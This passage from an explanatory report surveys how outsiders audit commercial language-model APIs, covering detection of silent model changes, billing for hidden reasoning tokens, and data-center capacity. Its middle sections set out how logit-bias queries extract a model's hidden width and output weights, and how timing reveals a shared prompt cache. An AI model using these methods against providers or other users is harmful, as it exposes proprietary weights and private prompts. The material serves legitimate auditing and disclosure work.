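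For GPT, Claude and Gemini, nobody outside the labs and their cloud partners has the weights, so the only available reference is an official endpoint, which the auditor has to assume serves the right model. If OpenAI quantized GPT-6 Astra for everyone, the official endpoint would change, and so would every reseller that honestly passes requests on to it. $P$ and $Q$ would change together, and every test in the table would accept the null hypothesis. When Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own endpoints, all nine matched, which is good evidence that OpenRouter passes on what OpenAI supplies but not evidence about which model that is.

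The closest thing to a second source is a cloud company that hosts the same model. Fang and colleagues' study used Amazon's service, not Anthropic's, as the reference for Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor could compare the two services, and a difference would at least be a reason to investigate. The comparison might detect a fault that affects one service much more than another, as Anthropic's misrouting of Sonnet 4 did in 2025. But that fault affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, so by the $1/r^2$ rule an auditor would have needed about 40 times as many replies as for a complete swap, all within that hour. The cloud companies also get their weights from Anthropic, so a change made before delivery would affect both services.

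An auditor can also save an official endpoint's replies and compare later replies with them. A match would show that the service had stayed the same, but not that it was serving the advertised model to begin with.

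## Measuring whether a closed model has changed

Outsiders can compare an endpoint's current replies with its past ones without a reference model, so this method works even for closed models such as GPT and Claude. The difficulty is telling a real change from the ordinary variation in replies without spending too much on requests.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. The result that drew the most attention was on identifying prime numbers. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

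Half the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "composite" would have scored 50%. GPT-4's June version gave that answer 98.7% of the time. It had also stopped showing its work, although the prompt asked it to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap between the versions came from whether the model worked through the problem in text.

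The first version of the study used only primes, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that neither version was really checking for divisors, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which a lab rarely repeats, and that fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, changes which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. They also objected to the coding task, which counted whether a reply would run exactly as written. The June version lost points for adding text around its code, whether or not the code was correct.

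Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers and still found a large fall in accuracy. Their result probably differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two groups chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could apparently spot the easy composites and guessed at the rest. The June version had therefore lost a useful behavior, but the March version had never been good at testing whether numbers are prime.

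Both teams compared snapshots that OpenAI offered as separate versions. They measured how much an update changed GPT-4's behavior but did not test whether OpenAI alters a model without changing its name.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Rerunning a benchmark is the obvious way to look for an unannounced change, but small changes require many runs. Suppose a model solves a share $p_1$ of its tasks in one month and $p_2$ in the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

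$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent trials in each month. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290. Telling 80% from 77% takes about 2,900.

Using the same tasks in both months reduces this number, because the score no longer depends on which tasks each test happened to include. A model might always solve 70% of the tasks, never solve 10%, and solve the remaining 20% half the time, for an average of 80%. If its success rate on the uncertain tasks falls to 35%, the average falls to 77%. Only the uncertain tasks add noise, so about 830 tasks, each run once a month, are enough to detect the drop. A tester who knew which tasks were uncertain could run only those, and would need about 170.

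In April 2026, BridgeMind AI, which runs a benchmark called BridgeBench, claimed that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude Opus 4.6, citing a drop in its accuracy on a test for invented facts from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had barely changed. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, described this difference as within normal variation.

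A more careful project, LiveNerf, screened 2,336 questions four times each and ran only 78 that Claude Opus 5.5 got right only some of the time (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). The model's accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, which is no detectable change. The smallest change the project could reliably detect was 6.6 percentage points, equivalent to only about 0.2 points on the full set of questions if the model's other answers stayed the same. However, a panel of uncertain questions cannot reveal new failures on questions the model used to get right every time. Hard questions can also be flawed. An audit of 80 candidates found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions.

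NinjaHawk also made some changes on purpose to see whether the panel would register them.

| Deliberate change | Accuracy, in points (± standard error) | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | −23% |

Accuracy could not reliably distinguish Opus 5 from its successor. Output length was a much clearer signal in all three cases, and recording it takes no extra work.

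A tester who runs a separate test at the 5% level every day for 30 days has a $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, chance of at least one false alarm even if the model never changes. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) brings the overall risk back to 5% or less, but each test then needs about twice as many trials to detect a change as reliably.

### Watching single tokens

A benchmark answer may take hundreds of tokens and yields only a "right" or "wrong". A single token can be enough if the endpoint returns log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the tester averages them over several requests. If $a_i$ is the average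 for token $i$ in the earlier period and $b_i$ the average in the later one, the test statistic for $n$ tokens is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|.$$

If the averages for three tokens change from −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 to −0.3, −1.7 and −4.2, then $S = 0.2$. A permutation test, like the one auditors use with a reference model, estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large.

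The team tested log-probability tracking and two other methods on 290 altered copies of five open models. It scored each method by the probability that a changed copy would look more different from the original than an unchanged copy would, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a test of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and the discrepancy test 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly log-probability tracking would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint, against $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the discrepancy test. All three methods had trouble detecting light adapter training, which moves the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

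The team then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, it counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. It found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, observed for a combined 6.9 years. If changes occur at random, the 95% upper confidence bound on their average rate is about 0.43 per endpoint per year for these endpoints, though smaller changes could have fallen below the threshold. When the team asked providers about some of the suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details.

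Providers can make this method harder to use. Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the team could reach returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A provider could also recognize the prompt "x" and keep answering it with the old model.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without log probabilities. Their method, B3IT, looks for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by $\Delta$, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

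$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

Suppose two tokens start with equal logits and a small update creates a difference of 0.01. At temperature $T = 1$, the probability of the favored token rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of replies to detect. At $T = 0.001$, it rises to more than 99.99%, and a handful of replies is enough to detect the change.

To find such prompts, the tester sends random single tokens three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different replies. For each later check, the team sent five of these prompts three times each. A prompt that is still evenly balanced will give three identical replies a quarter of the time, but all five will do so in about one check in 1,000. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale as before. The next-best text-only method scored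 0.61 at the same cost.

In a 23-day trial that checked 53 commercial endpoints daily, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record, since the hosting company Together AI had announced on January 29 that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model. Most such findings have no public record to confirm them. The trial used cheap endpoints, so it reveals little about flagship models. B3IT failed on two endpoints where the model's reasoning was hidden, because the tester could not see the first token. The same problem would arise with any closed model whose provider hides the reasoning and does not let customers turn it off.

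### Public trackers of coding assistants

Single-token tests are sensitive to a change but do not show whether the service got worse. Programmers who suspected it had built trackers that run coding tasks. One of the best known, MarginLab, runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of real software problems, through Anthropic's Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate has to reach 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant with 50 runs, 4.8 with 350, and 2.3 with 1,400.

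These thresholds make the tracker look more sensitive than it is, because a true drop of 13.8 points would cross the daily threshold only about half the time. The drop would have to be about 20 points for the tracker to have an 80% chance of detecting it. MarginLab's developer said on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the daily figures were "not super useful" and that the runs would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. A co-author of the original SWE-bench, also on Hacker News, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same price per task.

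The table applies MarginLab's figures to known faults in Claude Code. It assumes that the tracker already knew the normal pass rate exactly.

| Fault in 2026 | Days live | Runs at 50 a day | Smallest drop with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the software around the model, January 26–28 | 2 | 100 | About 14 points |
| Instruction to write less, April | 4 | 200 | About 10 points |
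| Lost reasoning, March–April | 15 | 750 | About 5 points |
| Lower default effort, March–April | 34 | 1,700 | About 3 points |

A member of the Claude Code team described the January fault on Hacker News and thanked people for reporting it. Two days of runs would have revealed only a severe drop. The instruction to write less lowered the score on one of Anthropic's own tests by 3%, a drop far too small for 200 runs to reveal. The bug that lost reasoning appeared only after a conversation had been idle for an hour, so a tracker that started each task in a new session would never have triggered it, however many runs it did. The lower default effort lasted long enough for a month of results to show a moderate drop, if the tracker used the default setting.

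AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a different design, which adds up small declines over time. Each day, the detector subtracts the median score from the running average, subtracts a further 0.01 as a tolerance, and adds the result to a running total. For coding, it raises an alarm when the total has climbed 0.30 above its lowest point. If scores run from 0 to 1, a steady shortfall of 0.06 (6 points out of 100) adds 0.05 a day and triggers an alarm after about six days. Random ups and downs mostly cancel, but a fault that lasts two days may be over before the alarm sounds. A separate hourly check looks for sudden collapses. In a replay of past data with 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50, it caught all of them, with a median delay of four hours.

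On November 8, 2026, none of AI Stupid Level's 75 detectors, which cover 25 models, had an active alarm. In September 2026, the site retracted 492 drift incidents because of a fault in its own measurements. It kept them, marked as retracted, in an archive of more than 1,600 change points and incidents. The operator takes no money from model providers, but it sells a service that steers customers away from models with active alarms, so it benefits commercially if people believe that models change overnight.

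Anyone tracking a closed model also needs to record which model answered each prompt. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Code sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and noted the switch in a separate log entry, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A tester who did not search the logs would have attributed the older model's answers to Fable 5.

### Other reasons a model can seem worse

Users' impressions of a model can change even when the model hasn't, for reasons that don't affect a fixed test. A programmer's project usually grows, and larger codebases are harder to modify, as a Hacker News commenter observed about one homemade tracker. The assistant may then fail more often on this month's work even though it could still do last month's equally well. Familiarity also affects users' impressions. Willison (2023) doubted the early complaints about GPT-4 and thought it more likely that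 people were noticing more of its flaws once the novelty had worn off.

Chance alone produces many sincere complaints. Suppose 100,000 users each give a model ten tasks a week, and it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. About 12,000 users will see four or more failures in a given week even if the model hasn't changed. Those who post about it will find thousands of others with the same experience, while people who had a good week have little reason to reply.

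Changes to the app are harder to rule out, because they can also lower scores on a fixed test. Fortune (2026) reported that in early February 2026 Opus 4.6 gained "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason about a task. It also reported that Claude Code's default effort fell a month later. A tester can run the same tasks through the app and directly through the API. If only the app's results get worse, the cause is probably in the app.

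Whether a tracker should count the effects of server load depends on what it is meant to detect. The SWE-bench co-author treated overloaded servers as a source of noise, and another commenter replied that this was exactly the kind of degradation a tracker should measure. Load is noise if the question is whether the weights changed. But testing Anthropic's assurance that quality does not depend on demand or time of day requires measuring the effects of load, which a tracker that runs once a day cannot do.

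### What a version name promises

Many providers offer version-pinned names, which identify a particular release of a model and suggest that it will stay the same. Anthropic has emphasized that it does not change a model's weights without changing the version number. Willison (2025) recalled this when a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025. The weights had stayed the same, as promised, but customers still got worse answers under the same name.

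Some model names do not refer to a fixed version. On August 12, 2026, AI Stupid Level recorded a new build of DeepSeek V4 Pro under an unchanged model name. Answers to the same tasks became twice as long and took 72% more time. Together AI's January redirect, which the company announced, affected Mistral customers even when they had specified an exact version number. Pinned versions also expire. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, so developers had to move to newer ones and researchers could not rerun old experiments.

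### From a change to its cause

A tester cannot tell from a shift in log probabilities alone whether the provider installed new weights, chips or software. Other measurements can narrow the possibilities. In one of the 37 cases that Chauvin and colleagues found, the reply tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which points to a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. Shorter output may indicate less reasoning, and a rise in refusals suggests a stricter safety filter, but a new system prompt could produce either effect.

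Outsiders have an even harder time verifying why a company changed a model than whether it did. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported speculation that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos. Anthropic denied that limited computing power was behind Claude Code's lower default effort. Outsiders could not check this denial from Claude's replies, which would have been the same whatever the reason.

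## Estimating hidden design and training cost from outside traces

Outsiders may be able to estimate things a lab has never published, such as a model's size, its mix of training text, or its training cost. They work from traces of the lab's normal operations: the scores the model gives to tokens, response times, bills, and the power supply of its data centers.

### A model's width

Just before a language model picks a token, it holds a list of $h$ numbers that represents the text so far. This $h$ is the model's hidden width. The software multiplies the list, $g$, by a grid of weights, $W$, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary:

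$$z = Wg.$$

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. The first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so each model's 32,000 token scores contained at most a few thousand independent numbers.

Suppose, for example, that a tiny model has width 2, its final numbers are $a$ and $b$, and its four tokens get the scores $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. One prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 1, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1). Every later list of scores must be a combination of these two. For instance, (3, 2, 5, 1) is three times the first plus twice the second. An observer who keeps collecting lists and finds that they are all combinations of the first two can conclude that the width is 2.

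For a real model, the observer puts the lists side by side in a table $Q$. Since $Q = WG$, where $G$ has only $h$ rows, the number of independent lists (the rank of $Q$) can't exceed $h$:

$$\mathrm{rank}(Q) \le h.$$

With more than $h$ varied prompts, the number of independent lists in $Q$ normally equals $h$. Rounding prevents any list from being an exact combination of the others, so in practice the observer calculates the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far it extends in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop.

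Two teams published this method in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested it on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and for five of them the estimated width was within 1 of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but an estimated width of 757. It turned out to use only 757 directions, so the method measures the width a model uses, which may be less than the width its designers gave it.

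No commercial API the team knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. A large bias $B$ pushes an unlikely token $i$ into the top five, next to the model's usual favorite, $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log probabilities that come back, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

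Each request gives the scores of four more tokens this way. Getting every score for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests, but finding the width takes only slightly more than $h$ scores for each prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, the team found widths of 1,024 for its ada model, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. OpenAI confirmed the figures. The team also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked it not to publish those widths. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the whole grid $W$, except for a change of coordinates that doesn't affect any output.

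Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true width to be 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and because faulty outputs would push the estimate up. The first reason is weak, since OpenAI did not use a power of two for babbage-002.

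They guessed from the width that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, as most known models of that width do. This step is even less certain, because the output scores don't show how many layers the model has. A standard model of width $h$ has roughly $12h^2$ weights per layer, so a model 4,096 wide would have about 6.4 billion weights in 32 layers and 12.9 billion in 64. Many models also have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token, so their total number of weights can be many times the number used per token.

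Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Hiding log probabilities is only a partial defense, because a customer can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, then work out its score from the bias needed. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this workaround would raise the cost of mapping all possible outputs from about $500 to $16,000. Removing the bias setting would stop the method, as far as they knew, but developers use the setting to block unwanted words.

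A provider can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding small random numbers in extra directions. Simply adding noise to the scores hides the width less well. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) still found a toy model's width of 64 when the noise was as large as the scores, though the estimate of $W$ became much less accurate.

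The method still works on an endpoint that accepts biases and returns log probabilities, but most endpoints on OpenRouter no longer return them. It also seems to recover only the last layer. In Khilar's toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one grid of the layer below could take other values without changing any output, and two networks of different sizes could produce identical scores. More requests would not help in these cases, because the outputs do not contain the missing information.

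Where the scores are available, outsiders can use them to narrow down the cause of a change. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if a model's scores change but the set of possible score lists stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A full retraining would also change the set.

### The mix of training data

Labs rarely publish what share of their training text came from each source, but the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can give outsiders some evidence. Most labs build theirs by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common in the sample.

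Suppose the sample contains only English prose and computer code. In every 1,000 characters, "th" occurs 30 times in the prose and 5 times in the code, while a double space occurs twice in the prose and 25 times in the code. If the program merged the double space first, the share of code, $c$, must satisfy

$$2(1-c) + 25c > 30(1-c) + 5c,$$

so more than 58% of the sample was code. These counts are invented, but thousands of real merges give thousands of such inequalities, which together leave little room for error if the observer has good examples of each kind of text.

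*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) accurately recovered the proportions of different kinds of training text for tokenizers trained on mixtures the researchers had chosen. For commercial models, the method estimated that the training text was 39% non-English for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 47% for Mistral NeMo's. It estimated about 60% code for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude at that time.

These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may be a small sample with a different mix from the model's own training text. A lab may also borrow a tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer extends GPT-3.5's, so its early merges reflect OpenAI's choices, not Meta's. The method also requires the list of merges, which a lab can decline to publish.

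### Shared caches

Response times can reveal part of how a provider runs its servers. With prompt caching, a reply starts sooner if the server has recently processed the same opening text. If all customers share the cache, an unusually fast reply suggests someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One user sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second user sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. For comparison, the team also sent new random prompts, which no cache could contain. They measured the time to the first token for 250 replies of each kind, and reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference in timing less than once in 100 million tests.

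The team detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them customers in different organizations shared a cache. At OpenAI, this shared cache served an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organization, as its documentation stated. After the team told the providers, at least five made changes. The team could not reconstruct other people's prompts word by word, because one wrong guess ends the match and each guess puts the tester's own prompt in the cache.

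A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The team found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek openly used a cache and the number of cached tokens it reported confirmed this.

The timings also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without looking at later ones, a design choice OpenAI had not published. A server can reuse work on the start of a prompt only if the model has this design, and the embedding model responded faster when a prompt began the same way as an earlier one, even if the endings differed. This inference assumes that the model is a transformer, as nearly all such models are.

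A reseller can undo a provider's separation of customers' caches. Fahey (2026) found in *CacheProbe* that, in late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks each kept customers' caches apart when customers used them directly. All three showed signs of sharing through OpenRouter's default mode, because OpenRouter sent everyone's requests from its own account and the providers treated them as coming from one customer. At Groq the sharing was complete. At OpenAI only 4.8% of requests hit another user's cache, far below Fahey's preset 50% threshold for evidence of sharing, but the prompts were random, so even a few hits are hard to explain without sharing. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own account keys for the providers.

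### Bills for reasoning that users cannot see

The bill is another trace, but customers must rely on a token count that only the provider can produce. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows a request to OpenAI's o4-mini in which the reply had 326 tokens but the bill covered 2,950. The other 2,624 were hidden reasoning. OpenAI and Google both state in their documentation that they charge for such tokens.

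A customer can count the 326 tokens but has to accept the provider's figure for the rest. Sending the same question again does not help much, because a model may reason for 500 tokens one time and 5,000 the next. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for adding hidden tokens to a bill without necessarily improving the answer. In the simplest form, the provider reports a higher number. A provider could also generate useless text and bill for it. The customer would then be overcharged even though the count was accurate.

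*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of several proposed audits, requires the provider to turn each hidden token, and each block of tokens, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The provider sends the auditor a short code calculated from all the lists, so that the auditor can detect any later change to them. The auditor then asks for a sample of the lists, checks it against the code, and uses small neural networks to judge whether the tokens fit their block and the block fits the answer. The audit caught up to 94.7% of cases when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake.

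The two neural checks also misjudged about 12% and 17% of honest samples. The full audit examines more blocks before flagging a provider, but a provider that fails may have to reveal its reasoning text to clear its name, which is what it wanted to avoid. The audit also requires the provider's participation.

Wang and colleagues' audit, PALACE, predicts the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. Its best versions came within 33% of the true number for 58% to 88% of answers, depending on the subject. That might expose a provider that tripled its counts, but a 20% increase on every bill would be well within the usual error. PALACE also learns from examples that the provider supplies.

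Even visible text leaves some room for cheating, because the same word can be one token or several. A model may produce "Morocco" as a single token while the provider bills for "Mor", "oc" and "co". Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, compare the reported length of each reply with the average length the model would use for the same text. If $E_i$ is the excess for reply $i$, the auditor starts with $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after each reply:

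$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1 + \lambda E_i).$$

For an honest provider, the expected value of $M$ stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore keep testing indefinitely and accuse the provider if $M$ reaches 20. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a steady excess of three tokens per reply would lead to an accusation after 12 replies, and an excess of half a token after 62. In experiments, the test caught cheating providers within about 70 replies. However, it requires the model's token probabilities, which closed labs would have to share with the auditor.

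In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defeated all three of these audits, because each relies on evidence the provider controls.

A provider could also make the model wordier and bill accurately for the extra words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, found that a hidden instruction to elaborate makes replies much longer, but that a second such instruction adds little. Their audit therefore asks each question twice, once normally and once with a request for more detail. If the request barely lengthens the replies, they may already be padded.

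| Audit | What it tests | Cheating detected | Errors on honest providers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoIn* | Hidden tokens | 40% with a tenth of tokens fake, up to 95% with heavy padding | 12% and 17% in its two component checks | The provider's cooperation |
| PALACE | Number of hidden tokens | Depends on the tolerance chosen | Estimate off by more than 33% for 12–42% of answers | Training examples from the provider |
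| Artola Velasco and colleagues | Token count for visible text | All cheating policies tested, within about 70 replies | Under 5% | The model's token probabilities |
| Chen and colleagues | Padding of visible text | 85%, averaged over the share of requests padded | Under 2% on average, 7% in the worst case | Forty ordinary requests |

The last audit is the only one that a customer can run alone. Its designers tested it on 15 anonymous third-party services that offered OpenAI models, and it flagged seven. They do not treat this as proof of padding, and newer models may also be more likely to fail because they respond less to a request for detail. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or a newer model, while none of the four that advertised GPT-4o mini failed. But services that advertised the same model also got different results, which the model's behavior alone would not explain.

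None of these audits can show that a lab's count of hidden tokens is accurate to within a few percent. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence outside the provider's control, such as signed records from the hardware. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a design for bills backed by such evidence.

### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, and many people doubted that this was possible. DeepSeek had published enough about the model for outsiders to check the figure with a few lines of arithmetic.

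V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. For $N$ active weights and $D$ tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

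DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, or about 9.6 billion seconds of work by one chip. To do the training computation in that time, each chip must have averaged about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The chip, NVIDIA's H800, can do about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ per second with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek got about 35% of its top speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, so 35% is ordinary. DeepSeek also did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip is twice as fast, and it reached only about 17% of the 8-bit top speed.

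The reported duration fits too. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports 55 days on 2,048 chips, and 2.664 million GPU-hours spread across that many chips comes to 54 days. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million for all stages. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

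The arithmetic shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. Anyone can count the weights, because DeepSeek released them, but the numbers of tokens and hours are known only from its report. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on 30 trillion tokens in the same number of hours, its chips would have needed to run at about 70% of their 16-bit speed, which is hard to believe. If it had used three times as many hours as it reported, the chips would have run at about 12% of that speed, which is poor but possible. The check is therefore good evidence that the run could have cost as little as DeepSeek reported, but weak evidence that DeepSeek left nothing out.

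The $5.6 million covers only the rental of 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed $2 an hour, not the full cost of creating the model from nothing. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the full price of buying the chips, and any benefit from training on rivals' outputs, which OpenAI alleged. Comparisons with the $50 million to $100 million often quoted for GPT-4 are fair only if both figures cover the same things.

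The best-known challenge came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. In January 2025 it estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the same generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. Even if the estimate is right, it does not conflict with DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, because a lab can spend little on one training run and still need a very expensive collection of chips for the research behind it. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and the V3 run would have used less than 1% of that.

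DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper about R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3. It put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, based on about 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips at the same rental price of $2 an hour. This figure excludes the cost of V3, so it is not the full cost of R1. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned older A100 chips and had used them in preparatory experiments, which confirms that the published totals omit some of the work.

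Outsiders can't do the same calculation for most closed models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's summary gives only a lower limit for $D$ and nothing for $N$.

### Power, permits and heat

Large data centers are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company announcements. Successive images show when a building gets its roof, cooling equipment and grid connection. Permits often list the number and size of the generators, and company filings may mention leases or purchases of chips.

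Cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat that the building must remove. Analysts can count the fans and chillers outside and estimate how much heat they can remove. This lets them estimate the site's power supply, and from that the number of chips. Suppose a site draws 150 megawatts, of which 125 reach the computers, and each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server. The site can then run about 100,000 chips. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, that many chips could repeat V3's pretraining in about 27 hours.

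Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment gives an upper limit, because an operator may install cooling long before the chips arrive or keep spare equipment for hot days. Converting megawatts into operations also requires a guess about which chips the data center uses, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

In 2025, thermal images taken from an aircraft contradicted the Memphis mayor's account of how many gas turbines xAI was running in the city. The turbines powered Colossus, the data center where xAI trains Grok, and the company had applied for a permit for 15 of them. In March the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 turbines at the site. The mayor, Paul Young, said publicly that only 15 were on and that xAI was storing the rest there. In April the group released the thermal images, which showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat.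 In July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

The thermal images are strong evidence against the mayor's account, because a turbine in storage is not hot. They cover only the moment the aircraft passed over, and they don't show how much electricity each turbine was producing or whether the mayor knew his information was wrong. Still, this is a rare case in which outsiders could test a statement about an AI company's operations without the company's help.

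Evidence of this kind can show that a company has enough power for a very large training run, or that it does not yet have enough for one it has announced. It cannot show whether the company is training a model, or which one. Chips use electricity and give off heat whether they are training a new model, running failed experiments or answering customers. The owner may have rented some of the chips to another company, and a lab can split one run across several sites. A utility that measured the load second by second might distinguish training from ordinary use, because thousands of chips in a training run pause together to exchange results. The pattern would not identify the model.

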